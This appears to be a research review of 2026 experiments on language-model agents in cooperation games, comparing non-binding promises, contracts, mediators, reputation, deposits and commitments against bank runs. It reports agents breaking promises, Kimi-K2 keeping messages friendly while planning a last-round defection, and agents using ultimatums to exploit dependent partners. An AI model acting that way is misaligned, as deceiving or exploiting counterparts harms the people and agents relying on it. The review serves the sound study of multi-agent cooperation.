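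Wyse and colleagues tested promises more directly. In their game, two players cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares to reach the opposite corner, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player that reaches its goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip; otherwise it gets nothing. The researchers instructed each agent to care only about its own score.

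The players could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but could refuse when the time came. The six models failed to keep an average of 32 per cent of these promises, sometimes perhaps because they had run out of chips. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to keep 1 per cent, and Qwen-3-30B failed to keep 94 per cent. On some boards, one player controlled the colour of both squares next to the goal. Once that player had secured its own route, it no longer needed its partner, and it refused to pay for these squares about 30 per cent of the time.

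The end of a repeated game creates the same temptation. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which the model Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last. Kimi's messages stayed friendly but avoided a clear promise about the final round. Another model rated Kimi's stated reasons for its moves, and the self-interest score rose from 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 94 in the tenth. Stated reasons may not reflect how a model chooses, and this is a single game picked as an illustration. But the defection is what theory predicts for a last round. Defecting against a cooperator gained 2 points in this game, so a deposit of more than 2, held until the end, would have removed the temptation.

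### Making the promises binding

Wyse and colleagues also let the players negotiate a contract before their first move. In the formal version, the players agreed which squares each would supply chips for, and a language model acting as judge turned the agreement into structured data. After both players approved it, the game transferred the chips automatically. A player that could no longer supply a promised chip scored zero for the whole game, a penalty similar to losing a very large deposit.

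In the natural-language version, the judge reread the whole negotiation at every move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. The table shows the results on boards where neither player could finish without the other's chips.

| Arrangement | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| Non-binding promises only | 61% |
| Formal contract as well | 79% |
| Natural-language contract as well | 46% |

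The judge's mistakes don't explain the poor result for natural-language contracts. It approved 1,155 moves under these contracts and was wrong about only three, each time because it confused a square with a nearby one. This count leaves out any moves it wrongly refused. The two kinds of contract also covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per player.

But each player needed two chips from the other, so most still had to make further deals to finish. Players proposed 1.4 further deals per game under natural-language contracts and 3.0 under formal ones. When they decided against a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time under natural-language contracts and 74 per cent under formal ones. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the players relied too much on what they had already agreed. If so, an incomplete commitment can be worse than none when an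 agent treats it as complete.

Formal contracts made the biggest difference when GPT-4.1 played against Qwen-3-30B, which kept only 6 of its 133 promises to GPT-4.1. The table shows their average scores on boards where each needed the other.

| | Non-binding promises only | With a formal contract |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1, moving first** | 0 | 54 |
| **Qwen-3-30B, moving second** | 8 | 47 |
| **GPT-4.1, moving second** | 3 | 49 |
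| **Qwen-3-30B, moving first** | 52 | 65 |

Even the model that broke its promises did better when it couldn't break them, which fits Schelling's point about the right to be sued.

A weaker contract gave each player some of the points its partner earned for finishing. A player could still break its promises, but might lose points by doing so. This contract reduced the share of promises broken at the squares next to the goal from about 30 to 21 per cent.

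Binding contracts matter less when neither side has to wait for the other to deliver. In another version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot. Formal contracts increased the share of games in which both players finished by 6 percentage points across all boards in this version (from 65 to 71 per cent), compared with 19 points when players relied on promises about later moves (from 60 to 79 per cent). In most of the experiments, each model played each board only once under each arrangement, against a copy of itself.

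### Contracts compared with mediators and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, each told to maximise its own points. The models played together in every possible combination and made more than 50,000 decisions.

The models played four games in which selfish choices lead to a poor result for everyone. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the dataset swap. The second was a three-player public goods game in which each player gains half a unit by not contributing. The third was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the player with the lower price earns a bonus, so each wants to undercut the other. The fourth was a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the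 other decides whether to share the returns.

Tewolde and colleagues added one of these mechanisms to each game:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, so they play five rounds on average. In the dataset swap, two agents that always cooperate can expect 10 units each. An agent that cheats immediately, and whose partner then always defects, can expect 3 + 4 = 7.
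- With reputation, players change partners every round but can see what their new partner did recently. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- A mediator is a set of published rules to which players can hand over their decision. In the dataset swap, it could cooperate for both agents if both hand over, and defect for an agent that hands over alone. Handing over is then never worse than defecting, and gives an agent 2 instead of 1 if the other does the same.
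- A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do.

Every agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the group voted on the proposals. Each agent then decided whether to use the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully. The last column shows what happened when models that earned more became more common.

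| Mechanism | Average across all models | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The differences between the mechanisms are harder to explain by theory alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediators and contracts, but universal defection is also an equilibrium under all of them. How much the models cooperate therefore depends on how easily they find the cooperative equilibrium.

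Contracts made this easier because a group needed only one good proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. An agent under such a contract didn't need to predict its partner's move. Contracts were harder to design for the trust game, where most models succeeded only half to two-thirds of the time. In a separate coordination game, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and the small Qwen model to the better equilibrium, perhaps because the contracts were too complicated.

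Mediators did worse on average mainly because those two models often failed to hand over their decisions to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified one action as best but still chose at random; its stated reason was to "stay unpredictable".

Reputation worked badly because the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. A good record is useful as collateral only if it earns better treatment. Giving the models more information about past behaviour seems to have reduced cooperation further.

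Tewolde and colleagues studied selection by simulating a population that began with equal numbers of each model. Over 1,000 steps, each model's share of the population grew or shrank according to its payoff. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models died out. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the shares of the models that failed to cooperate shrank instead. This suggests that competition between users looking for the most profitable agent need not destroy cooperation if the rules are good. But the models didn't change during the simulation, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained them to find loopholes in contracts.

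Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one combination. The reported margins of error for contracts and mediators overlap. Newer models have replaced all six models tested, and may be better at designing or exploiting contracts. Enforcement was also perfect, since every payment was correct and based on what each player had actually done.

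### Who gets the gains

A contract can bring about cooperation and still give most of the benefit to one side. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 1.14 when contracts were available. This is more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, so other players must have been paying it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

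Wyse and colleagues found that the form of the contract affected how players shared the gains. On half of their boards, the red player could finish alone but the blue player needed help. Formal contracts about who paid for which squares raised the blue player's average score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the red player's.

The stronger side received more under contracts about points. On 39 per cent of these boards, only one player was due to receive any points from the other. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the red player first demanded all 20 points that the blue player would earn for finishing, then settled for 18 and gave nothing in return. GPT-4.1 secured 12.9 more points than it gave when it could see how much the blue player needed it, compared with 5.1 more when each player's situation was hidden from the other.

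Red players that presented an offer as final secured 7.4 more points than they gave, on average. Nothing bound them to walk away if the blue player refused, so these ultimatums were not commitments. The ultimatums may not have caused the better terms, since a player may be more likely to issue one when it is already in a strong position. Refusing to help is also milder than threatening an attack. Still, the results show that models told to be selfish will exploit a partner's dependence on them.

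### A deposit that only just works

Among the 24 games in *M3-BENCH* is one in which both agents post a deposit of 2 units before choosing whether to keep an agreement. An agent that breaks it alone loses its deposit to the other. The payoffs are:

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **A breaks it** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without the deposits, an agent that cheated a cooperator would get 5 and leave its partner with nothing. The deposit exactly cancels the gain from cheating, so an agent that is certain its partner will keep the agreement gets 3 whether it cooperates or cheats. A breach therefore need not mean that the agent misunderstood or ignored the deposit. With deposits of 2.5 units, a breach would reduce the agent's payoff from 3 to 2.5 and would be easier to interpret.

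Xie and colleagues score behaviour in this task on four equally weighted measures: how often agents break the agreement, how much more they cooperate than without deposits, how well they honour their commitments, and how close their payoffs come to the best possible. Their main results average this task with five other two-player games. Across all six games, the 11 models scored between 78 and 89 out of 100 for behaviour, while 50 human participants scored 82. Because the averages include games about loans, insurance and bargaining, they don't show how much the deposit improved behaviour.

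### Commitments that prevent a run on a bank

In a bank run, depositors may all want the bank to survive but withdraw because they expect others to. Staying is worthwhile for each depositor if enough others stay, so a bank run is closer to the choice between two record formats than to a prisoner's dilemma. A commitment to stay can therefore help by changing what the other depositors expect.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested this with seven models in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*. In the first setting, a bank run, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. Withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at a discount, which leaves less for everyone else. In the second, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower. In the third, 15 investors decide whether to pledge money to a project that needs 14 pledges. In each simulation, one model played all the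 roles.

Fu and colleagues compared three voluntary commitment schemes, each enforced by the simulation, with a baseline that had no commitments. In the first, the bank, borrower or project founder offered to pay participants who promised not to leave, but owed the payment only if the venture succeeded. In the second, it asked for the same commitment without offering payment, and participants could leave after one round's notice. In the third, participants formed their own coalition, shared information about their positions and could leave after giving notice.

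| Share of runs that succeeded | Bank run | Loan renewal | Project funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid commitments | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid agreements | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalitions | 74% | 57% | 86% |

All three schemes helped on average, but paid commitments never gave the highest total payoff, even in project funding, where they produced the most successes. One reason is that the promised payments added to what the bank owed and made it less secure, so it made few offers. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units under paid commitments, compared with 10.2 under unpaid agreements and 11.9 under coalitions.

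The comparison doesn't prove that paying for commitments is a mistake, because the schemes also differed in how participants could leave and in what they could learn about one another. Better information may explain much of the coalitions' success. An experiment would have to change only the payment to measure its effect.

Early commitments seem to have reassured others. Across all the schemes, 82 per cent of runs succeeded when participants committed more than 45 per cent of the funds in the first three rounds, compared with 37 per cent when they committed 10 per cent or less. In one bank run, a depositor played by Claude Sonnet set its own chance of withdrawing at 5 per cent, giving as reasons that others had committed about 5.6 units and that nobody had withdrawn. But early commitment may also be a sign that the depositors were already confident.

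The benefits varied greatly between models. With coalitions, the bank survived every run played by five of the models, but only one of the ten runs played by the two GPT models. Fu and colleagues ran each model only five times in each combination of setting and scheme, so small differences mean little. When they tightened financial conditions and retested four of the models with coalitions, the bank still survived 15 of 20 runs.

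### Burning and threats

None of these experiments let an agent burn resources or put a deposit behind a threat. All the commitments were promises or agreements, which the game software enforced. No agent had to trust a smart contract, the mechanism *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* proposed, and none risked its operator's real money. The results are therefore much better evidence of whether models can use a reliable contract than of whether they would believe a costly signal or give in to extortion.

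Models may respond to signals that have no agreed meaning. In single-round games, Buscemi and colleagues found that agents' choices depended on the numbers their partners had sent, but not on random numbers presented in the same way. But those numbers cost nothing to send, so the finding doesn't show whether a model would draw the right conclusion from a costly signal.

The format game would be a simple way to test this. One model could burn 2 units before both chose a format, and the experimenters could see whether its partner then switched to the format the first model preferred. They should compare the result with what happens after an accidental burn, as in the Wrocław experiment.

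The extortion example would test whether models distinguish a burn from a deposit. A target that follows the payoffs should refuse A's demand if A has burned 4 units but pay if A has deposited them. A target that paid in both cases might be treating any large expense as a sign of determination, as many of Quek's survey respondents seem to have done.

The experimenters should also let the target refuse and see what A does. A model trained to avoid causing harm might give up its deposit and call off the attack. If other agents knew this, the deposit would not make the model's threats credible, even if it was large enough to bind an agent that cared only about its payoff.
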